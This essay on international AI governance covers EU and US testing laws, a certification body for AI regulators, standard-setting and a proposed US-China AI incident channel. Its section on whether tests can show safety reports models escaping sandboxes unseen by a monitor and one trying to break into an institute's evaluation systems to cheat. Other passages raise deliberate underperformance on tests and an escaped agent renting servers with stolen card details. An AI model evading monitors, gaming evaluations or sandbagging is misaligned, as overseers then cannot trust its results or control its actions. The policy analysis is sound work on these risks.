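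These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights. Some of them largely do not develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A diligent outsider could confirm only about half of the promises, but the companies did not necessarily break the rest. This is still a serious problem for a treaty, because a foreign government would often be in the outsider's position. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled.

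### What domestic law requires

The European Union has the closest legal equivalent to the treaty. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties, which apply whether or not it signs the code. The code also overlaps with a governance audit. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company has to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

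The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Withdrawal from the market is the closest current law comes to a power to pause AI development, but it would not stop a company from training a model in Texas.

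So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its enforcement arm, the AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The newsletter also covers an open letter from three civil society groups, who complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results itself, as the treaty's institutes would.

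American rules are looser and come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers' main duties under the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, are to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights, report publicly on their models and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials gain the power to check, and learn what later laws should contain.

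California's Senate Bill 53 is weaker on checking compliance. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that required yearly independent audits and tied fines to the cost of the computing. Senate Bill 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that amount.

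*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed the first American law to require audits of AI companies on 6 July 2026. The duty starts only in January 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published framework, so a company that promises little should pass easily. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but it was dropped in later negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan federal discussion draft under which the government would license the private bodies that audit large developers, which would give the United States something like the treaty's accredited auditors.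 None of the three state laws appears to let an agency halt a training run.

Some Chinese experts favour similar practices. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by two researchers in Beijing and one at Cambridge, recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. Its contributors assessed 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at evaluation and verification. The report does not represent any government's position. It differs from the treaty in defining frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, and in leaving out military uses.

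### Can tests show that a model is safe?

Critics of required testing argue that nobody can yet test a model well enough to call it safe. A small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm. UK AISI, which studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

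A poor score on a test of dangerous capabilities is less reassuring than it used to be. Righetti argued that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. Treating failure as a sign of safety assumes that the model performed as well as it could and that the testers could see what it was doing, and evidence from 2026 weakens both assumptions.

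Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, drew on UK AISI's pre-release tests of models and found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models working without written steps could solve only mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about forty.

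In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an unnoticed escape.

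Models also cheat on tests. UK AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The institute caught this attempt, but it treats its overall count of cheating attempts as a minimum.

This is a particular problem for safety cases. In the template that UK AISI published for cyberattacks, the developer argues that a model poses little risk of a serious attack because it cannot carry one out. That argument is becoming harder to make for the best American models, which completed most of the simulated attack on a company network. Their developers will have to argue instead that safeguards and monitors would catch any misuse, which depends on the kind of oversight that Taylor and colleagues found to be weakening.

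However, the experiments were deliberately harsh. The researchers ordered the models to escape and used a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Models that had to leave certain things out of their written reasoning struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study gives no figures on how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

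Even an unreliable test can reveal a danger. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during an audit, the institute has grounds for a pause, whatever the model did in its other tests. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires proof of safety, but much weaker against one that requires developers to look for danger and stop when they find it.

### A duty to test that can be updated

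A state can promise to make developers submit to the best tests available, even though it cannot guarantee that every model on its territory is safe. This would be a duty of effort, like the one held by states that sponsor deep-sea mining. The judges who defined that duty in 2011 added that it can become stricter as scientific knowledge grows, and that riskier activities require more care. By the same reasoning, a government that tested 2028 models with only 2024 tests could be in breach even if nobody had amended the treaty.

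The institutes could publish a list of current tests and revise it together with the compute threshold. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour a framework convention, suggest that its negotiators name the planned protocols at the start and set dates for negotiating them. That would help prevent governments from interpreting "best available" to suit themselves.

Negotiators could make a duty of effort easier to enforce by making its procedural steps duties of result. Much like the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used, these steps could be checked with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the institute had access to the weights, whether auditors visited before training began, and whether a run stopped within ten days of an adverse finding. Only the quality of the tests would remain a duty of effort. If testers could not tell whether a model's risk was acceptable, the treaty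 could require a pause of a few weeks while the developer supplied more evidence. Training could then resume unless the institute found an unacceptable risk.

A government could meet all these treaty duties and still fail to stop a dangerous model. Anyone who thinks one such model could do irreversible damage will find that hard to accept. Miotti and Wasil would instead prohibit training above a fixed threshold.

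## Jurisdictional certification and common technical standards

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an outside organisation examine the regulators. This International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, not companies or models, and certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified states. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from one set of rules in every market.

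The plan covers civilian AI, which is all AI except what a state builds under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought limits on military AI would take much longer to negotiate.

### How a state would earn a certificate

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics. These would set out what a state's regulator must require of developers and let the state choose its own legal means. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would apply before training and describe its method, data and hardware. Companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training would also need a company licence, which would depend on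 their security and compliance record.

Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need licences too. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed companies. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure is now far below the frontier, but the proposal allows for adjustments.

Next, the IAIO would check whether each state's laws contain the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. Enforcement is much harder to judge from documents. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, grades countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on the text of their laws, and Trager and colleagues want something similar for AI. Examiners might ask how many engineers the regulator employs, whether it has ever refused a licence, and what it did about a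 company that skipped a test.

The home regulator, rather than the examiners, would test the leading models and keep companies' secrets from foreign officials. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though the state would still impose any penalties.

Finally, certified states would refuse imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified states and would withhold specialised chips and other inputs from them. The IAIO could require states to put these restrictions into law to be certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid them. Most agreements instead depend on governments finding the political will to punish a violator, which each government would rather leave to others. But if one or two large markets left, others could drop their restrictions too.

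States could do all this without a treaty, by passing similar trade laws and recognising a private certifier. Under a treaty, each party would promise to adopt the standards, admit the examiners and apply the trade rules. Other parties could check most of this easily, because laws are public and a refusal to admit examiners would be hard to hide.

### The record in aviation, shipping and banking

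Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators and publishes how far each complies with its standards. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but its members can. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained officials there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

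ICAO's auditors had rated the United States highly for safety oversight, but the FAA left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could also miss a serious flaw and keep its certificate, so other certified states should remain free to block a particular model.

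Trager and colleagues also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO's founding treaty was signed, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft improved greatly over those years, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states on how well they apply its conventions, including how they oversee the ships they register. Ports in other countries can detain or turn away ships from states that do badly. From 2006, European inspectors applying the IMO's convention on seafarer training repeatedly found shortcomings in the Philippines. The European Union threatened to stop recognising Philippine certificates, which about 50,000 officers on EU ships relied on. In response, the Philippines reformed its system, and in March 2023 the European Commission decided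 to keep recognising the certificates.

But shipowners can choose where to register their ships. After the sanctions on Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers moved to registries with little capacity to inspect them, such as Gabon's. Some claimed flags that countries had never granted them. An AI company might also look for a lenient state, although moving a data center is harder than changing a ship's registration. Withholding chips from uncertified states is meant to remove this option.

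The FATF has no founding treaty. It places countries with weak controls on a grey or black list, and foreign banks then treat business with them as risky. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but that trends in money laundering itself are very hard to measure. Neither Denmark nor Estonia was on a list from 2007 to 2015, when about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, flowed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank in one of Europe's largest money-laundering scandals.

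All three organisations are better at finding a missing law or an understaffed agency than at noticing when a respected agency has overlooked a dangerous company. The second problem matters more for frontier AI, because a handful of companies in two countries develop most of it.

The three regimes also depend on large markets to punish those who fail. The FAA has influence because foreign airlines need to fly to the United States. But in AI, the United States is the main supplier. Since no federal agency there appears able to license or stop a training run, an honest examiner would have to refuse the country a certificate today. Other members would then have to shut out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which few governments would do because their own companies use those models every day. The plan could put pressure on smaller states, but it would need the United States as a founding member.

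### Who writes AI standards

An examiner also needs a standard to apply. Several bodies write standards for AI, but as of late 2026 none appears to have published one that sets a pass mark for a dangerous capability in a frontier model.

| Body | Who takes part | Work on AI | Gap for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (international standards organisations) | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how an organisation manages AI | No limit on what a model may be able to do |
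| CEN and CENELEC (European standards bodies) | European national standards bodies | Standards for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act | Frontier developers use a separate code of practice |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies | Standards mainly for networks and media | No tests for dangerous capabilities |
| National institutes | Government scientists | Voluntary frameworks and joint work on test methods | No common pass mark and no binding force |

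A company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by showing that it has policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Anthropic received one in January 2025. The certificate is some evidence of orderly management, but a company could hold it while building a model that helps people make weapons.

The European standards carry more legal weight because, once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. The committee drafting them missed its first deadline of April 2025. It focuses mainly on AI in settings such as hiring and credit, where the harms are more familiar and easier to specify.

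The national institutes have come closest to what the IAIO would need. They are working out common ways to measure and evaluate models through their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Chesterman and Hall, 2026, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*). China was not a founding member of the network and has its own AI Safety Governance Framework. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists this framework alongside American and Singaporean ones, warns that global governance is becoming fragmented, and calls for widely accepted standards as early as possible.

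An instruction such as "evaluate the model for serious risks" is too vague to serve as a standard, because two regulators could apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions. A usable standard would have to specify which version of the model to test, whether its safeguards are on, what tools it has, and how hard the testers must try. It would also have to state what result counts as dangerous, what the developer must do after a dangerous result, and how long a safe result stays valid.

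### Turning a duty to test into a standard

Suppose negotiators have agreed that developers must "test for dangerous biological capability". Testing could begin with automated questions about laboratory work, and any model above a certain score would go on to a trial with people. Testers would randomly divide volunteers with no training in biology into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the model with its refusals removed. Everyone would attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks, which experts had chosen because making a weapon would take similar skills. After a fixed period, such as eight weeks, the testers would count how many people in each group had finished.

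The pass mark could be that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's effect must be below 10 percentage points. In other words, the trial must make an increase of 10 points or more unlikely. Say that 10 of 100 people finish without the model and 14 of 100 finish with it. The observed increase is 4 points, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100) ≈ 0.09,

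or 9 points either way. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a 5-point decrease to a 13-point increase, so the model fails. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to 4.5 points and the upper end would be 8.5, so the model would pass.

Under a simpler rule, a model would pass if the trial found no statistically significant increase. The model would pass both trials under that rule. Developers could then improve their chances by recruiting fewer people, because a small trial rarely finds a significant effect. The choice between the two rules determines who bears the burden of proof, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty left open. The 10-point figure is also a political decision, because laboratory results cannot determine how much extra danger a government should accept.

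The report would identify the exact model, its tools and the state of its safeguards. It would describe the volunteers and the tasks, give all the results, including those of people who dropped out, and list any departure from the original plan. The full version would go only to the home regulator, because details of what worked could help an attacker. The IAIO would receive a summary and the regulator's decision. During an examination, IAIO staff could pick a few cases and, without seeing the model's weights, ask how the regulator had checked the trial and what it had done about a failure.

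A trial like this takes months and, at the larger size, requires 800 volunteers, while a developer may replace the model within half a year. The standard could let a developer rely on an earlier trial if the new model scores no higher on the automated questions. That would save time, but the comparison would be reliable only if the new model had not deliberately done badly on those questions.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

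China is building its own organisation that could agree on standards. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). SESEC, a European standardisation office in China, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country.

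China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more at that point and appears not to be in force yet.

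Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the agreement article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include aligning members' "governance rules and technical standards", training, matching suppliers to customers and encouraging open-source development, but not inspection or certification. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the focus would be on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South. At least at first, WAICO will look more like a development agency than like the IAIO.

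The organisation could still matter for standards. Its council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 states join, 26 make a quorum, and 18 votes would carry a decision when only 26 attend and all vote. Companies may contribute to the budget if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help pay for the body that coordinates the rules for its products.

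SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. That seems likely for members with few experts, especially if the standards come with training and equipment. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and influence any future UN rules, but a mandate to align standards is weak grounds for expecting binding principles. Because China is the only member with leading frontier developers, WAICO could at most produce standards for one of the two main developer states.

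### Speed and influence

International standards often take around three years to write, and a test for frontier models may be out of date within one. ICAO partly solves this problem by letting its council adopt, by a two-thirds vote, new standards that take effect unless a majority of member states object. The IMO changes many of its technical rules in a similar way. An AI organisation could keep general duties in the treaty and put tests in an annex that it updates this way. It should not copy ICAO's rule that lets states depart from a standard by giving notice, or should at least withhold certification from states that do so.

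Faster voting does not help if the standard-setters lack the necessary technical knowledge. For example, they may need to know how efficient the latest training methods are to choose a sensible compute threshold, but companies and governments prefer to keep that information secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, much as intelligence services pass information to the International Atomic Energy Agency without revealing their sources. They concede that other states would find such advice less convincing. The United States and China might not find each other's advice convincing at all.

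The same concentration of knowledge lets rich states write the rules. Chesterman and Hall expect many countries to import rules and tools that they had no say in designing. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and give other seats to states without frontier companies and to civil society. Smaller states would gain some say, but the leaders would keep most of the influence. That is a fair objection, although smaller states have even less say now, when American and Chinese agencies choose their own tests.

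Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states rather than wait for the United States and China. Their proposed international agency would support common standards for testing and incident reports and help governments train regulators, but it would not license every model. Without the United States and China, the coalition could write a good standard but would have to rely on companies in those countries to submit their models.

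### Whether trade law allows the import ban

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another's products, with exceptions for measures that protect life and health or essential security. A measure that relies on the health exception must pass a necessity test. Judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to that goal and how much it restricts trade, and ask whether a less restrictive alternative is available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass, provided they reduce the risks.

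A WTO dispute over shrimp imports is a close precedent. A 1989 American law barred shrimp from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, partly because the United States had pressed other countries to copy its programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted other equally effective methods, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. An IAIO would be in a similar legal position if it let states choose their own legal means and gave every state a fair chance of a certificate.

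Governments could also invoke the security exception, but it gives them less discretion than it appears to. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that judges may review whether the conditions for using the exception exist.

The breadth of the proposed ban is a bigger problem than its principle. Engineers now use AI to design and program many kinds of goods, so a ban on everything that embodies uncertified AI could cover a car because an uncertified model helped write its braking software. Customs officers could not detect that, and a government would struggle to show that such a broad ban was necessary. A rule against selling access to uncertified models, or running them in commercial data centers, would be easier to defend and enforce, but it would not stop people from downloading uncertified open-weight models and running them on their own computers.

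## The US–China channel for warning of AI incidents

Common standards take years to write, but two governments can agree much sooner to tell each other when something has gone wrong. The United States and China took a first step towards such an agreement after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, when both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither announcement is a treaty or requires anyone to send a warning.

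### Two versions of the announcement

The American version is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version is one of eight points in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are almost the same. In the American text the two countries "established" the dialogue and will hold the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas in the Chinese text they "agree on the establishment" of it and will hold the next exchange "in November 2026". In both, the two countries agreed to establish the channel, so it did not exist yet.

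The most visible difference is that the American text calls the agreement a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with a channel for "SI incidents", because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This hardly matters in a political announcement, but in a treaty, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that an "SI incident" must involve a system far more capable than people, which would exclude most incidents.

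The United States proposed the channel. Bessent raised it with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

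Two days before those talks, CNN had reported a near miss that shows why such a line might be useful. 王智远 (2026) retells the story in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel. It is unclear whether the channel would cover it, since no model had escaped or attacked anything. A separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries agreed to conclude as soon as possible, might suit such a case better.

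The governments also disagree about what the channel should lead to. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

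### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

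Bessent said that either side should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would allow a government to send a warning but not require it to. Read literally, it would also cover only incidents involving the warning side's own models, which would leave out an American discovery that a Chinese open-weight model was causing damage on American servers.

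Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

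It is harder to tell whether officials held the promised dialogue. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a result or announced that the channel is open, though officials may have met without saying so. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

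### What is still missing

A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would work on specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists questions that the public statements do not answer: which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not report.

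Defining an incident is the hardest part. According to 王智远, the two sides disagree mainly about who decides that a threat is serious, and China insists on equal treatment so that neither side can set the threshold alone. The same commentary cites a count by CLTR, a British research group, of 306 cases of AI acting out of its users' control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If the threshold were low enough to include all of these, the channel would be useless because nobody would treat its messages as emergencies. Bessent had earlier named runaway agents as one of the main risks on which the two sides should agree (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話*, 2026), but most runaway agents do little harm.

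Staffing matters as much. The US Treasury has led the talks, but it is an unlikely place to find someone who can assess an escaped model in the middle of the night. As of late September, China had not said who would take the calls. The two countries' existing lines show that a call can be refused. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

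The governments also have not said what the receiver may do with a warning. The receiver could protect its own networks, but it could also publish the warning to embarrass the sender, or use it to learn how to attack the same target.

### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments have already answered most of these questions for nuclear accidents. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force in October. Both the United States and China are parties.

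The trigger has three parts. There must be an accident at a reactor or in another listed activity, such as storing waste or transporting fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be at risk of crossing one, in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. Even a severe accident does not count if its release stays inside the country.

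Once these conditions are met, the state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention sets no deadline in hours. The first notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. The state must then promptly supply the information it has about the facility, the likely cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It must send updates as the situation develops and answer requests for more information. Countries that receive the information may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Each party names a contact point that is available at all times.

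The main gap in the duty is that it does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. States may report these voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they intended to.

States have had little reason to use the convention, because few accidents since 1986 have come close to requiring notification. Japan was in contact with the agency from the first day of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that Japan had not warned it before the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected the radioactive metal ruthenium-106, and no state reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied being the source. The amounts were too small to endanger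 anyone in Europe, so Russia may have had no duty to report even if the plant was responsible.

### What an AI version could say

An AI agreement between the United States and China could follow the same plan. In plain words, it might read:

1. **When to warn.** A party must warn the other when an AI system built or run on its territory has caused serious harm in the other's territory, or is likely to. It must also warn when such a system is acting outside its operator's control and can reach computers there, or when someone has stolen the weights of a model that its own testers class as dangerous.
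2. **How fast.** Companies must tell their government within 12 hours of discovering such an incident. The government must warn the other party within six hours of that, and send an update every day until the danger is over.
3. **What to include.** The notice gives the time and nature of the incident, what the system is doing, how to recognise it, what the sender has done to stop it and what the receiver can do. It need not include weights, code or training methods.
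4. **What the receiver may do.** It may use the notice to protect people and computers, and may pass it to companies that need it for this. It may not publish it without consent or use it for an attack.
5. **Who answers.** Each party keeps an office open day and night, with a technical expert on call, and the two offices test the line every day.
6. **Responsibility.** A notice is not an admission of fault, and it does not excuse a deliberate attack.

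Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in Hangzhou at 2 a.m. and starts renting servers in Virginia with stolen card details. The company notices at 9 a.m. It has until 9 p.m. to tell Beijing, which then has until 3 a.m. to warn Washington, 25 hours after the escape. That is less than half the time the Soviet Union took to disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but it is too slow for software that can copy itself in minutes. Officials should therefore be free to send a one-line warning immediately and add the details later.

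The company's deadline for reporting an incident is as important as the government's, because a government cannot warn others about an incident it hasn't heard of. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The US federal government would need its own, faster rule.

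The draft covers military systems, but both governments would probably exempt them, as their predecessors did with nuclear weapons. The draft exempts models that misbehave in a closed test without reaching anything outside it. This would keep warnings few, but it would also leave out the early signs of trouble that other developers could learn most from.

### Singapore's pilot and the aviation model

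Singapore has proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modeled on aviation. Aviation has separate systems for accidents and near misses, and an AI scheme could borrow from both.

After an aircraft accident, the state where it happened must promptly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state of its operator. These states can send representatives to the investigation, which is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The equivalent for AI would be to notify the country where a model was developed as well as the countries where it did harm. The September announcements don't mention this, although an open-weight model can fail in a country with which its developer has had no contact.

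The United States has had a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else would have discovered.

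A neutral country could do the same for AI companies. A developer in California and one in Beijing could each send Singapore a description of how an agent got past its controls, and Singapore could publish both without naming either company. This would be too slow for an emergency, but it would build a collection of cases from which governments could learn how the risks are changing. Yuyuan Tantian considers such a collection the basis of all later regulation. It would also cover the closed-test failures that a warning treaty would leave out. But there are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess the company from the kind of model.

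### What a warning gives away

A government that reports an AI incident to a rival also reveals information about its own country's AI. If Washington warned that an unreleased model had broken into a bank's network on its own, Beijing would learn that an American company had such a model and had failed to contain it. The United States has more to lose because its companies have the more advanced models. They will usually run into a new kind of failure first, so most of the early warnings would go from Washington to Beijing.

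The danger is most serious when the notice describes an unfixed software flaw. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report such flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this helps state hackers stockpile them. An American official would be reluctant to tell China about another one. The notice should therefore leave out the flaw, and the company involved should report it to the software's maintainers.

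The sender also gains from an early warning. If the escaped agent from Hangzhou got into an American power company, investigators would trace the attack to China and might well conclude that the Chinese state was behind it. Beijing would have its best chance of being believed if it sent a warning before they found the attack. A government could abuse this by attacking on purpose and then blaming a runaway agent, so under the draft a notice does not excuse the sender from anything. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

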